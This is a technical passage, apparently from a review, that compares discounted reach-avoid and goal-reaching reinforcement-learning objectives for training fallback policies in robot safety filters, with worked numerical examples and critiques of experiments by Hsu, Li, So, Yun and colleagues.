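The undiscounted values are all negative, as they should be. With a discount of 0.9, the third state's value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35, the second's is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.35) = −0.115, and the first's is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.115), or about +0.20. The discounted equation therefore excludes the first state, although the system reaches the target safely from there. The first state is included once the discount rises above about 0.93, so a discount of 0.99 includes it.

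The first state fails because each step carries a 10% chance of stopping, and stopping far from the target incurs a large penalty, set by l. If the designer caps l at 1 outside the target, the target set stays the same, but the first state now scores −0.09 at a discount of 0.9 and is included. Only the signs of the margins determine the set in the undiscounted equation, but with discounting their sizes matter too, and large values of l far from the target shrink the accepted set.

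Longer paths need discounts much closer to 1. Suppose l is 1 everywhere outside the target, the target is 0.5 deep, and the clearance never drops below 0.5. A state N steps away then scores 1 − 1.5γᴺ, which is negative for up to 3 steps at a discount of 0.9, 40 steps at 0.99 and 405 steps at 0.999. For a robot that acts 20 times a second, a filter with a discount of 0.99 would accept only states within two seconds of the target.

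But high discounts make learning slow. The contraction guarantees that the largest error halves within 7 full updates at a discount of 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Hsu and colleagues report that when they started training at 0.99, convergence was extremely slow and the network did not learn the value function well. In some of their tasks they therefore started at 0.8 and halved the gap between the discount and 1 after every twentieth of the training run, up to a limit of 0.999999. Each stage then starts from values that are already nearly right for it. On the problem of the upward-drifting point, the accepted set stayed close to the target at first and spread outwards as the discount rose.

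### Exact solutions and trained networks

The theorem holds for the exact solution of the discounted equation but not for a trained critic, which can overestimate or underestimate a state's value. In the tests by Hsu and colleagues, the learned policy failed from some states that the critic had rated as successes.

Errors are also likely to be on the dangerous side, because the update takes a minimum over the next actions. When the estimates for several actions are noisy, the lowest is often too low by chance, and the update passes this optimistic error on to earlier states. Hsu and colleagues train with double Q-learning, in which one network picks the next action and another evaluates it. This reduces the bias, but the theorem still doesn't apply.

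*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proves that its Bellman operator is a contraction for the simpler problem of reaching a target with no failure set. It leaves reach-avoid problems to future work and lists as an open question whether the learned approximation provably converges to the Bellman equation's solution during training.

### A discount that leaves the sign alone

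Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the discount in a different place. They multiply both margins by a factor that shrinks with time, so the score for stopping at step t becomes

max{ γᵗ l(sₜ), max over k ≤ t of γᵏ g(sₖ) }.

Discounting multiplies the score by a positive factor, which doesn't change its sign. So for any discount between 0 and 1, a path has a negative score at some step if and only if it reaches the target before any failure. The designer doesn't need to raise the discount during training to recover the full set.

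The formulation is meant for games against a disturbance that tries to keep the system out of the target or push it into failure. At each step the control moves first, and the disturbance can respond to that move but does not know the later ones. A state belongs to the reach-avoid set only if the control succeeds against every such opponent, with no deadline for arrival. The Bellman equation, with the signs reversed from the original, is

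V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γ min over u of max over d of V(s₊) } }.

The discounted equation differs from the undiscounted one only by the factor γ in front of the next value, which makes it a contraction. At a discount of 0.9, the four states in the chain score −0.405, −0.45, −0.5 and −1. The first state's score is negative, so it is included in the reach-avoid set. It is still included at a discount of 0.5, where it scores −0.125.

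In this version, a value of zero no longer means success; only strictly negative values do. For the stuck robot, the equation reduces to V = 0.9V, so V = 0 even though the robot never arrives. The longer it waits, the less its distance from the target counts. Li and colleagues use this property in the 2022 paper. If l is 1 everywhere, so that there is no target, V is zero exactly on the maximal safe set and positive elsewhere. If g is −1 everywhere, so that nothing counts as failure, V is negative exactly on the reach set.

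The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues extends the idea to continuous time, where the factor decays exponentially and every decay rate gives the same set. Its proof requires the target and constraint sets to be open, meaning that they exclude their boundaries. This is because a robot can keep approaching the target without ever reaching it. If the robot halves its distance at every step, its target margin runs through 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The lowest value the margin approaches is zero, so a test for "zero or below" would accept this robot.

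The value also gives guarantees about arrival time and clearance, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) shows. Suppose V(s) = −0.2, the discount is 0.95, and the target is at most 0.5 deep. If the system arrives at step t, the depth multiplied by 0.95ᵗ must be at least 0.2, so the system can arrive within 17 steps. Its clearance must be at least 0.2 at every step until it arrives.

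This objective does reward speed, because late arrivals count for less, and the discount determines how strongly. Suppose the tight path passes the obstacle at step 5 with 0.05 m to spare and arrives at step 10, while the wide path passes it at step 7 with 0.40 m to spare and arrives at step 14. Both end 0.5 deep in the target. At a discount of 0.95 they score −0.04 and −0.24, so the wide path wins. Below a discount of about 0.77, the tight path wins. The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues proves more generally that if a faster and a slower policy are equally good at one discount, a sufficiently low discount favours the faster one.

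One advantage of a low discount is that it makes V smoother. Suppose one time step can multiply the distance between two neighbouring states by at most L. If γL is below 1, V has no jumps, and it changes no faster from state to state than the steeper of the two margins. In the example of the point on a line, L is 1.01, so any discount below about 0.990 works. Hsu and colleagues have to push the discount towards 1 to recover the whole set, and the jump at x = 0.5 then comes back. The 2024 paper also claims that if the older method solves N equations with rising discounts, the new one should in theory need only 1/N of the time. That assumes every stage takes equally long, which is doubtful because the early stages have low discounts and converge faster.

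Discounting also makes the values of distant states fade toward zero. With a discount of 0.95, an arrival after 300 steps scores at best −0.5 × 0.95³⁰⁰, or about −0.0000001, which no trained network can reliably distinguish from the zero of a robot that never arrives. At 0.99, the same arrival scores at best about −0.025, which is easier to detect. But for a system in which L is 1.2, smoothness requires a discount of at most about 0.83, and even an arrival after 50 steps then scores less than 0.0001 below zero. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, whose value function fades in the same way, argues that adjusting the discount alone cannot remove the effect, and adds a correction factor calculated from successful runs only.

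In 2022, Li and colleagues recognized that a network's errors could make the learned set too large, so they borrowed conservative Q-learning, which in their version adds a small constant λ to the value at every update. The exact solution of the shifted equation is then higher than V by between λ and λ/(1 − γ), so its negative region lies inside the true set. With λ = 0.01 and a discount of γ = 0.95, the shift is between 0.01 and 0.20. But a state 77 steps from a target of depth 0.5 has a value no lower than −0.0097 before the shift, so even the smallest shift excludes it and every state further away.

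## Experiments that compare the two objectives

Few experiments have compared policies trained on each objective in the same system. The most direct comparison is in a 2021 paper by Hsu and colleagues, who used a point that drifts upward at constant speed and can steer only sideways. Policies trained on a sum of rewards often passed close to obstacles. However, the two sets of runs differed in more than the objective, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results the objective caused.

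### The drifting point

At each step the controller chooses between left, right and straight up. In the reach-avoid runs, l is the signed distance to the target box, and g is based on the distances to the three obstacles and the outer frame. In the goal-reaching runs, the reward is 1 for each step that ends in the target, −ρ for each step that ends in the failure set, and 0 for all other steps. The paper minimises costs, so its signs are reversed. Hsu and colleagues tried ρ values of 0.1 and 1. A run ended only when the point hit the outer frame.

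Each learner trained a small network, with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units, for 400,000 updates. The training was repeated 50 times, and the policies were tested from 1,281 start states spread over the map. The score was how often the point reached the target without a failure on the way. No policy could score 100% because success is impossible from some start states, such as those above the target. The paper therefore marks the best possible score, calculated from the geometry.

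The reach-avoid policies ended with a higher success rate than the policies trained on the sum with a penalty of 1, and they learned much faster than those trained with a penalty of 0.1. The paper shows the success rates only as curves, so the size of the gap is unclear. Training on the sum produced a decent reach-avoid set only with a penalty of 1. Even then, the paths often came close to the obstacles, while the reach-avoid paths stayed farther away.

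A small penalty can also give a positive score to a state that has no safe path to the target. If the only path is the shortcut from the earlier example, which hits an obstacle at step 5 and reaches the target at step 10, the state's score is +0.52 with a penalty of 0.1 and −0.18 with a penalty of 1.

The near misses probably have a different cause from the one in the earlier example, where the tight path scored higher because it was four steps shorter. The drifting point always climbs at the same speed, so all paths that enter the box from below arrive at the same step. The sum therefore gives the same score to paths that pass close to the obstacle and paths that stay far from it, and training favors neither. As a result, the experiment provides little evidence about whether rewarding speed makes policies pass closer to obstacles. Testing that would require a system in which the fastest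 route is also the one closest to the obstacles.

The point also can't stop, so its target box can't serve as a base set. The success rate measures how often the policies reach the box safely, not how large a set a safety filter could protect.

### Two thin obstacles

Hsu and colleagues then used the same dynamics on a second map with one target and two thin obstacles. The reach-avoid policy succeeded from nearly all the states in the reach-avoid set, with some errors around the set's upper boundary. The policy trained on the sum got the right result only near the target.

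The thinness of the obstacles may be part of the reason, because the sum charges for each step inside an obstacle. Suppose the penalty is 1 and a path through an obstacle spends six steps in the target, from step 10 to step 15. A path around the obstacle enters the box from the side three steps later, so it spends only three steps there. At a discount of 0.95 they score as follows:

| Path | Reward in the target | Penalty | Score |
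|---|---|---|---|
| Through a thin obstacle (step 5) | 3.17 | 0.77 | 2.40 |
| Through a thick obstacle (steps 5 to 7) | 3.17 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Around the obstacle | 1.46 | 0 | 1.46 |

Going around the thick obstacle gives a higher sum than going through it, but for the thin obstacle, going through gives the higher sum. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 was enough on every map only because the reward came once, on arrival. Here the point receives the reward at every step it spends in the box.

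Hsu and colleagues then ended each training run as soon as the point hit an obstacle. The policy improved, especially at the two sides of the map, but the point still hit obstacles in the central region, where they block its way to the target. The researchers suggest that the value changes too abruptly at the upper edge of the obstacles. Good values spread backwards from the target during training, and a sharp jump may keep them from reaching the states below.

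If that is right, the failures come from the learner rather than the objective, because when a collision ends the run, the best policy for the sum goes around the obstacles wherever it can. The paper also argues more broadly that a sum is only a proxy for reaching the target safely, while the reach-avoid objective expresses that goal exactly. This argument explains the trouble with low penalties well, but not the failures in the centre of this map, where the two objectives agree on which states can succeed.

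### What else differed between the runs

The discount was 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the reach-avoid objective, and it wasn't the only other difference.

| | Sum of rewards | Reach-avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a path | Discounted total | Worst margin up to the best stopping time |
| Information at each step | Whether the point is in the target or the failure set | Signed distance to each |
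| Discount | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| Penalty | 0.1 or 1 | None |

The discount could account for some of the sum's poor results. A reward 60 steps away is worth 0.046 at a discount of 0.95 and 0.994 at 0.9999. If discounting leaves little of the reward at more distant states, one would expect the policy to work only near the target. But the high discount may have held back the reach-avoid runs. Hsu and colleagues kept it at 0.9999 throughout this comparison, despite their own warning about starting at a high discount.

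Using the same discount for both objectives wouldn't make the comparison fair. At a discount of 0.95, the reach-avoid objective could exclude most of the map. For the target of depth 0.5 in the earlier example, the discounted value would be negative only within seven steps of the target. At 0.9999, the reward for a distant goal would still count in the goal-reaching sum, but estimates of that sum might take much longer to converge.

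A cleaner test would train each objective at the same range of discounts and report every result, not just the best. It would hold fixed the network, the number of updates, the start states, the rule for ending a run and the tuning effort. It would also have to separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of the information the learner gets. For example, the sum could also use distances, as a reward for progress and a penalty for low clearance, and the reach-avoid objective could use binary margins. Because the two critics' values measure different things, the comparison should instead use simulated runs of the finished policies, with and without disturbances, and record the smallest clearance in each.

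Their other tests can't settle the matter, because on the simulated car and the lunar lander Hsu and colleagues trained only the reach-avoid objective.

### RC-PPO: reaching the target at the lowest cost

A later study provides some evidence that the difference in information matters. So and colleagues developed RC-PPO (Reach Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization) for tasks in which a system must reach a target without failure while using as little as possible of resources such as energy. They compared it with goal-reaching methods on six simulated systems, including a pendulum, a running robot and a small drone in wind. All methods used a discount of 0.99.

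The baselines were:

- contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to reach goals and ignores the cost
- CPPO, a constrained method, with three different limits on the average cost
- RESPO, a constrained method that also estimates the chance of entering the failure set
- two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, each trained on a weighted sum with a low or a high weight on cost and failure

So and colleagues set the cost limits after running their own method, RC-PPO. The highest limit was RC-PPO's average cost, and the others were a third and a tenth of that.

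With a sparse reward, given only at the target, the baselines rarely got there safely, and RC-PPO had the highest success rate on every task. But RC-PPO had more information to learn from, because its target margin was based on distance. When So and colleagues retrained the baselines with an additional reward for getting closer, the best of them reached the target about as often as RC-PPO. The added reward was of a form that doesn't change which policy is best, so it probably helped by making that policy easier to learn. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from the sparse reward, and the same could be true of the drifting point.

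RC-PPO kept its advantage in cost, which was up to 57% lower than that of existing methods. On the pendulum, which has to swing upright with a weak motor, seven of the ten methods always succeeded in the runs without noise. Their results were:

| Method | Extra cost without noise | Extra cost with large noise |
|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 35.3 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 92.0 | 179.2 |
| PPO, low weight | 97.7 | 150.2 |
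| SAC, low weight | 156.3 | 270.5 |
| CPPO, highest limit | 212.7 | 298.4 |
| CPPO, middle limit | 223.2 | 209.0 |
| Contrastive learning | 228.3 | 261.1 |

RC-PPO uses less energy because it swings the pendulum back and forth to build up speed, which takes longer. Its lead over the next-best method shrinks from 62% without noise to 12% when large random errors disturb the motor commands. The pendulum task has no failure set, so these figures don't measure how well the methods avoid failure.

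### Why a weighted sum falls short

A policy must first reach the target safely, and cost only matters among the policies that do. A weighted sum can't represent this priority directly because it trades reaching the target against cost. In an example from So and colleagues, no weight on cost leads to the right policy. The system in this example starts in A or B with equal probability and has two options in each.

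| Start | Option | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheap route to a target | 10 | 10 |
| A | Expensive route to a target | 20 | 20 |
| B | Only route to a target | 30 | 20 |
| B | Give up | 0 | 0 |

The right policy takes the low-cost route from A and the only route from B. If the score is the reward minus w times the cost, the low-cost route scores best from A only when w is at least 1, and the route from B scores best only when w is at most 2/3, so no single weight satisfies both conditions.

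The example depends on giving different targets different rewards, and it isn't obvious why a designer would do that. If every target has a reward of 20, any positive weight below 2/3 gives the right policy. Knowing that reaching a target never needs to cost more than 30 is enough to choose suitable rewards in this case, although So and colleagues argue that the choice requires knowing the optimal policy.

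Discounting brings the difficulty back, even with equal rewards. Suppose the lower-cost route from A takes 80 steps, the other route from A and the route from B take 20 each, and the whole cost of a route is incurred at the start. With a discount of 0.99 and a weight of 1, the reward has to be above 36.7 to make the route from B worthwhile. But the lower-cost route from A wins only if the reward is below 27.0, because a larger reward loses more to discounting over the 60 extra steps than the route saves in cost. No reward works for both starts, and changing the weight doesn't help because only the ratio of reward to weight matters. The pendulum has a similar conflict, because its lowest-cost way up is slow.

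A limit on the average cost is also hard to choose. With equal rewards in the example, the limit must be exactly 20, the average cost of the right policy. A lower limit forces the policy to give up on some runs from B, while a higher one allows it to sometimes skip the low-cost route from A. RC-PPO also did better than the best trade-offs among the 75 combinations of reward and cost weights that So and colleagues tried for PPO.

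RC-PPO instead treats the cost as a budget. It adds two numbers to the state: a marker y, which changes from −1 to +1 at the first failure and stays there, and the remaining budget z. A run succeeds if at some step

max{ l(s), C·y, −z } ≤ 0,

where C is any positive number. This condition holds only if the system is in the target, has never failed and hasn't overspent. The training covers many starting budgets, and afterwards a search finds the smallest budget with which the policy still succeeds from a given state. In effect, every start gets its own cost limit.

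However, training a fallback policy this way would not favor keeping extra distance from obstacles, because the marker y records only whether a failure has happened. If a path close to an obstacle uses less energy than one farther away, RC-PPO favors the closer path.

So and colleagues name two other limitations. Two policies that both miss the target can get the same value even if only one crashes. The theory also assumes that actions have fully predictable results, which rules out the common practice of training in a randomly varied simulator. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* addresses the version of the problem with random dynamics.

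### Newer comparisons

The closest recent comparison is in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* by Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026). They tested a new method, DOHJ-PPO, against ten others on four simulated systems, including a hopping robot and an F-16 aircraft. The ten include Hsu and colleagues' reach-avoid objective, RC-PPO, RESPO and several methods that add reward and penalty together. Each policy ran 1,000 times from random start states.

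In one group of tasks, the system had to reach a target and avoid failure both before and after arriving. Most of the older methods either reached the target or avoided failure in most runs, but few did both on the harder systems. DOHJ-PPO came first or second on every task. When Sharpless and colleagues added moderate noise to the running robot task, DOHJ-PPO still beat the next-best method by 8 to 22%, but at the highest noise level all methods did equally badly.

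These results don't isolate the effect of choosing a sum or a reach-avoid objective. The objective by Hsu and colleagues ignores everything after arrival, so the test includes a requirement that its policies weren't trained to meet. The methods also use different learning algorithms. Still, a success rate of this kind comes close to measuring what matters for a filter. If the start states are spread evenly over a region, the success rate estimates the share of that region from which the policy can bring the system to safety.

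A short search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study that trains fallback policies with both objectives on one system and compares the sets they protect. Several recent studies compare something else:

- Yun and colleagues measure the protected set, but they compare a learned fallback policy with a hand-designed one.
- Begzadić and colleagues compare a reach-avoid filter with one that only avoids failure and with no filter at all.
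- Kim and colleagues compare three filter designs that use hand-designed fallback policies.
- *RECREG* (2026) trains its fallback policy only to avoid failure, without a target to reach.

Computing time is unlikely to prevent a comparison of the two objectives. Yun and colleagues trained a fallback policy for a vehicle with three state variables in 14 minutes on one graphics processor. They also measured the policy's protected set on a dense grid, so repeating the procedure with a goal-reaching objective would provide the missing comparison for at least one small system.

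## Early arrival or clearance: two ways to write a reach-avoid objective

Yun and colleagues trained their fallback policy with an objective that combines features of both families. A run succeeds only if the system reaches the target before any failure, as in the margin-based objective of Hsu and colleagues, and shorter successful runs score higher, as with a sparse goal reward. They call the score the safe-arrival value and compute it without using any distances.

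### One reward, at the first safe arrival

Three yes-or-no indicators describe each state s. The indicator b(s) is 1 in the base set, which serves as the target, and f(s) is 1 in the failure set. The third, c(s) = 1 − b(s) − f(s), is 1 everywhere else, where the run is still undecided. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on scores

sum over k of βᵏ · c(s₀) · c(s₁) · … · c(sₖ₋₁) · b(sₖ).

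The product of the c's is 1 up to and including the step when the path first enters the target or failure set, and 0 afterward. A path that first enters the target after N steps, without failing on the way, therefore scores βᴺ, and every other path scores 0. Larger values are better here, unlike in the margin-based objective.

The robot that cut through an obstacle at step 2 and reached its target at step 4 gets these numbers:

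| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the target, b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In the failure set, f | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided, c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrival at step 4 earns nothing because the gate closed after the collision.

The value V(s) is the best score that any control can achieve from s, and it satisfies

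V(s) = b(s) + β c(s) · max over u of V(s₊).

The update is a contraction, so the equation has only one bounded solution. For the robot stuck in a safe place outside its target, the equation becomes V = βV, whose only solution is V = 0. An estimate that is too high shrinks by the factor β at every update.

Yun and colleagues credit the indicators to a 2010 paper by Sean Summers and John Lygeros on systems with random behaviour. Most later work on this formulation used dynamic programming or linear programming. Yun and colleagues turned the formulation into a method for training neural networks that choose continuous actions, such as a thrust or a turn rate.

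They also identify the best actions. Let d(s) be the fewest steps in which any control can bring the system safely from s to the base set. Then V(s) = β^d(s), and wherever safe arrival is possible, an action is best exactly when it lowers d by one, so the best policy always takes a shortest safe path. Without a discount, every action that keeps safe arrival possible would tie for best. Waiting is often such an action, so a policy could choose a best action at every step and never arrive.

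Outside the reach-avoid set, every action scores 0, so a robot that stands still in a safe place scores the same as one that drives into a wall, unless the designer adds a second criterion.

### Why the discount no longer shrinks the set

Discounting is equivalent to ending the episode after each step with probability 1 − β, as in the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues. V(s) is then the probability that the system arrives safely before the episode ends.

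The two versions differ in how they score an interrupted run. The margin-based version penalizes it, which can cause a good state to be rejected. The safe-arrival version gives it a score of 0, and averaging zeros with a positive score produces a smaller number that is still positive.

The earlier chain of four states shows the effect:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
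| Margin-based value, discount 0.9 | +0.20 (rejected) | −0.12 | −0.35 | −1 |
| Safe-arrival value, discount 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Safe-arrival value, discount 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |

If actions have fully predictable results, the states with a positive safe-arrival value are exactly the reach-avoid set, for any discount strictly between 0 and 1. In 2022, Li and colleagues gave the margin-based value the same property by discounting the margins.

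The discount used by Hsu and colleagues errs towards rejecting good states. They point out that an earlier discounted objective, for avoiding failure without a target, did not guarantee this. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, show the opposite error in another discounted objective of that kind. They computed the safe states of a simulated inverted pendulum with random disturbances and compared them with a discounted margin-based approximation. With a discount of about 0.97 per step, the approximation included states from which every policy has some chance of leaving the permitted range. At 0.99 it included slightly too many states, and it was most accurate without a discount.

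The safe-arrival set is also exact only when the value function is solved exactly. Like the values of Li and colleagues, safe-arrival values shrink towards 0 as the number of steps to arrival grows. A critic with errors of about 0.05 can detect arrivals up to 58 steps away at a discount factor of 0.95, and up to 298 steps away at 0.99.

Choosing the right action takes even more precision, because the critic has to distinguish arrival in N steps from arrival in N + 1. The gap between the two values is βᴺ(1 − β), which is largest at β = N/(N + 1). For a target 100 steps away, the best discount is about 0.99, which gives a gap of only 0.0037. At 0.95 the gap is 0.0003. In theory, the designer can recover the set without raising the discount, but in practice still has to match it to the distances that matter.

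### What speed does to the protected set

In the summed goal-reaching objectives, reaching the goal sooner could outweigh a collision. With this objective, a path through an obstacle scores 0 and any safe path scores more than 0, so speed affects only how safe paths rank against each other and can't remove a state from the protected set.

When the filter simulates the fallback policy for a fixed time, a policy that reaches the base set sooner can increase the number of states the filter accepts. Suppose the filter looks 12 steps ahead, and from some state a tight path reaches the base set in 10 steps and a wide one in 14. The filter can accept the state if the policy takes the tight path, but has to reject it if the policy takes the wide one, because the simulation ends before the policy arrives. The exact safe-arrival policy arrives as early as possible from every state. If the simulation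 is exact, the filter can therefore accept every state that some fallback policy could bring to the base set within the look-ahead, whatever its length.

A longer look-ahead would also recover the state, but it takes more computing time at every decision. In Yun and colleagues' filter, each extra simulated step also adds constraints to the optimisation problem that corrects the action.

A trained network can fall short of this ideal, which brings back some of the old difficulty. Training maximises the average score over many start states, so a network that can't do well from all of them may fail from some in order to arrive sooner from others. With two equally likely starts and a discount of 0.95, a policy that arrives safely from both in 30 steps averages 0.215. A policy that arrives from one in 10 steps and collides from the other averages 0.299, although it protects half as many states.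 The first policy scores higher only if the discount is above about 0.966. A low discount is therefore riskier than the theorem implies when the network can't do well from every start.

### A sparse reward under another name

Consider an ordinary sparse reward of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step, in a simulator that ends the run at the target or at the first failure. A safe arrival after N steps scores βᴺ, and everything else scores 0. This is the safe-arrival objective exactly. (Some programs discount the reward from the step before arrival, which multiplies every score by the same constant and leaves the ranking alone.)

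So the use of a sum doesn't by itself make an objective unsafe. What separates the two families is whether anything else in the score can outweigh a failure. Small changes to the reward can move it from one family to the other, as the path that hits an obstacle at step 5 and the safe detour of 30 steps show at a discount of 0.95:

| Reward | When the run ends | Path through the obstacle | Safe detour |
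|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival | Target or failure | 0 | 0.215 |
| 1 on arrival, −1 at a collision | Target or failure | −0.774 | 0.215 |
| 1 on arrival | Target only | 0.599 | 0.215 |
| −1 per step | Target or failure | −4.52 | −15.71 |
| Distance gained on the target, in metres | Target or failure | 4.52 | −0.34 |

The last row assumes that the robot starts 10 metres from the target, moves one metre per step, and must first move 10 metres farther from the target to take the detour. A robot that collides keeps the reward for the five metres it moved towards the target. A robot that takes the detour is penalized for moving away early on, when discounting has hardly reduced the penalty.

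The collision penalty in the second row is harmless and can help. With predictable actions, it doesn't change the best policy inside the reach-avoid set, because that policy never collides. Outside the set, only the penalty makes standing still better than hitting a wall. A filter with a perfect model keeps the system inside the set, but a gust of wind might push it out.

### When outcomes depend on chance

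The claim that nothing can outweigh a failure holds only when actions have predictable results. If a path succeeds only with some probability, its score is an average, and the discount β determines how much risk is acceptable for an earlier arrival. Maximizing the score can favor a path that is m steps shorter even if its collision probability is as high as 1 − βᵐ. For the four steps between the tight path and the wide one, that limit is 18.5% at a discount of 0.95, 3.9% at 0.99 and 0.4% at 0.999. A discount that doesn't affect the reach-avoid set in a predictable system can therefore make a policy take large collision risks when wind makes the results of its actions uncertain.

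Without a discount, the average score is the probability of arriving safely, so arriving sooner at greater risk no longer raises it. But a policy that maximises this probability may still fail often, because staying safe without arriving scores no better than failing.

In an example from Omidi and colleagues, a ship crosses a river in random wind towards a port, with an island in the way and a shallow area where it can anchor. The policy that maximises the chance of reaching the port gets there in 67% of cases and hits the island or leaves the river in the other 33%. When the ship is also required to stay safe with 95% probability, it anchors permanently in 87% of cases and reaches the port in 8%. For a fallback policy, ending at the anchorage is as good as reaching the port. If the designer includes the anchorage in the base set, the policy will use it without a separate safety requirement.

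### Is the margin or the indicator easier to learn?

Yun and colleagues object to margin-based critics mainly on practical grounds. The critic has to learn numbers that depend on how the designer scaled and shaped l and g, although the task is only to reach one set before the other. They write that stable training then requires a warm start with a standard reinforcement learning objective and a gradually rising discount. They argue that an indicator-based critic learns only whether and how soon the system arrives, so ordinary training methods suffice.

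The 2021 experiments partly support this. Hsu and colleagues list the discount, the size of the network and the size of the memory of past steps as the settings that mattered most. For the two tasks with six state variables, a lunar lander and a pursuit game between two cars, they raised the discount gradually and warm-started the network by fitting it to the margins, rather than by training it on a standard reinforcement learning objective. For the simulated car with three variables, they fitted the network first but kept the discount at 0.9999. In the comparison on the drifting point they did neither, and the margin-based policy still outperformed the one trained on the sum of rewards. So "requires" is too strong for small systems, though it describes the larger ones fairly well.

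The criticism also applies to some margin-based objectives more than others. In Li and colleagues' version, the discount factor doesn't change the reach-avoid set, so there is one less reason to raise it. The scale of the margins still affects which path the policy takes.

By contrast, the terminated sum of Hsu and colleagues failed behind thin obstacles. It resembles the safe-arrival objective, but it penalized collisions and rewarded every step in the target rather than only the arrival. Hsu and colleagues tentatively attributed the failure to an abrupt change in value at the edge of an obstacle. That explanation would also apply to the safe-arrival value, which can be close to 1 just outside an obstacle and is 0 just inside. The margin-based value has no such jump at the edge, because close to an obstacle it can't be lower than g, which rises smoothly through zero.

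Margins also have a drawback with thin obstacles. Inside an obstacle 10 centimetres thick, g never exceeds 0.05, so a small error in the critic can make the obstacle look like free space. The indicator is 1 everywhere inside the obstacle, regardless of its thickness.

The two groups also worked on very different problems:

| | Margin-based, Hsu and colleagues | Terminated sum, Hsu and colleagues | Safe arrival, Yun and colleagues |
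|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Double Q-learning | Double Q-learning | Actor and critic |
| State variables | 2, 3 and 6 | 2 | 3 and 10 |
| Actions | A choice of 3 to 9 | A choice of 3 | Continuous |
| Discount | 0.9999, or rising to 0.999999 | 0.95 | Any between 0 and 1, in theory |
| Failure set | Obstacles, outer limits, another car | Thin obstacles and an outer frame | Limits on position and heading; a ceiling |

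The last row may matter most. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, the vehicle has to stay in its lane and keep its heading within 60 degrees of straight ahead, and the drone has to stay below a ceiling. Neither has to steer around an obstacle between it and the base set, so their good results are little evidence about the case in which the terminated sum failed. They also didn't train a margin-based policy for comparison, so their experiments don't test the complaint about margins.

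The two objectives also differ in how much they depend on the learner happening to reach the target during training, which the table leaves out. A safe-arrival critic gets no useful signal until some run reaches the base set, whereas margins provide a measure of the distance to the target at every step. This can matter a lot. In the study by So and colleagues, methods with a sparse reward rarely reached the target. Yun and colleagues let the designer choose the start states for training. Starting close to the base set produces early successes, and correct values can then spread outwards one step at a time. This works in a simulator that can begin a run anywhere, but it is much less practical on a physical robot.

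A fairly small experiment could settle most of the dispute by training policies on both objectives, with the same learning algorithm, on the lane-keeping vehicle and the map with thin obstacles. If Yun and colleagues are right, multiplying l by ten should disrupt the margin-based runs but not the safe-arrival runs. Making the obstacles thicker should help the safe-arrival runs if thinness causes their failures, but not if the jump in value does, since the jump is just as large at a thick obstacle. Moving the training starts away from the target would show how much the indicator-based objective depends on reaching the target by chance. The experiment should compare the policies by the share of states from which simulated runs succeed within the filter's look-ahead, since the two critics' values aren't comparable.

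### When clearance is worth the slower arrival

Even a perfectly trained safe-arrival policy takes the tight path with 0.05 m of clearance, because arriving in 10 steps always scores higher than arriving in 14. Whether this is a fault depends on how far the real system can stray from the simulated one. If the largest possible deviation is 0.04 m, both paths are safe and the four extra steps have no benefit.

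Sensing error is the simplest case. If the robot's position estimate is off by up to 0.1 m, the simulation starts from the wrong place. Arriving sooner doesn't correct that, so only clearance helps. The error can also make the robot register an arrival when it is still just outside the base set. The safe-arrival objective gives no reward for moving farther into the base set once the robot reaches its edge, so the designer would have to train on a slightly smaller base set.

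Model errors and disturbances such as wind accumulate during the run, so they make slow paths riskier as well as tight ones. Suppose each step adds at most 0.01 m of error, and the tight path passes the obstacle at step 5 and the wide path at step 7. If errors simply add, they can reach 0.05 m on the tight path, enough to use up all its clearance, and 0.07 m on the wide path, less than a fifth of its 0.40 m clearance.

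In an unstable system, earlier errors also grow. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 before adding another 0.01 m, the results are:

| | Tight path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance at the obstacle | 0.05 m | 0.40 m |
| Possible error at the obstacle | 0.07 m | 0.13 m |
| Depth reached in the target | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| Possible error on arrival | 0.26 m | 0.59 m |

The tight path may hit the obstacle and the wide path may miss the target, so neither can pass a check that allows for the worst error. A path that clears the obstacle by 0.15 m at step 6 and reaches the target at step 11 would pass the check, with worst-case errors of 0.10 m at the obstacle and 0.32 m at the target. A good fallback policy corrects many deviations, which keeps the error's growth factor down and strengthens the case for clearance over early arrival.

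If the designer knows a bound on the error, the safe-arrival objective can account for it by treating every state with less clearance than that bound as a failure. With a bound of 0.1 m and a discount of 0.95, the tight path scores 0 and the wide path scores 0.488. The policy then takes the fastest route that keeps the required distance. However, this rules out every passage too narrow to keep that distance, and a robot that starts 0.05 m from an obstacle counts as having already failed.

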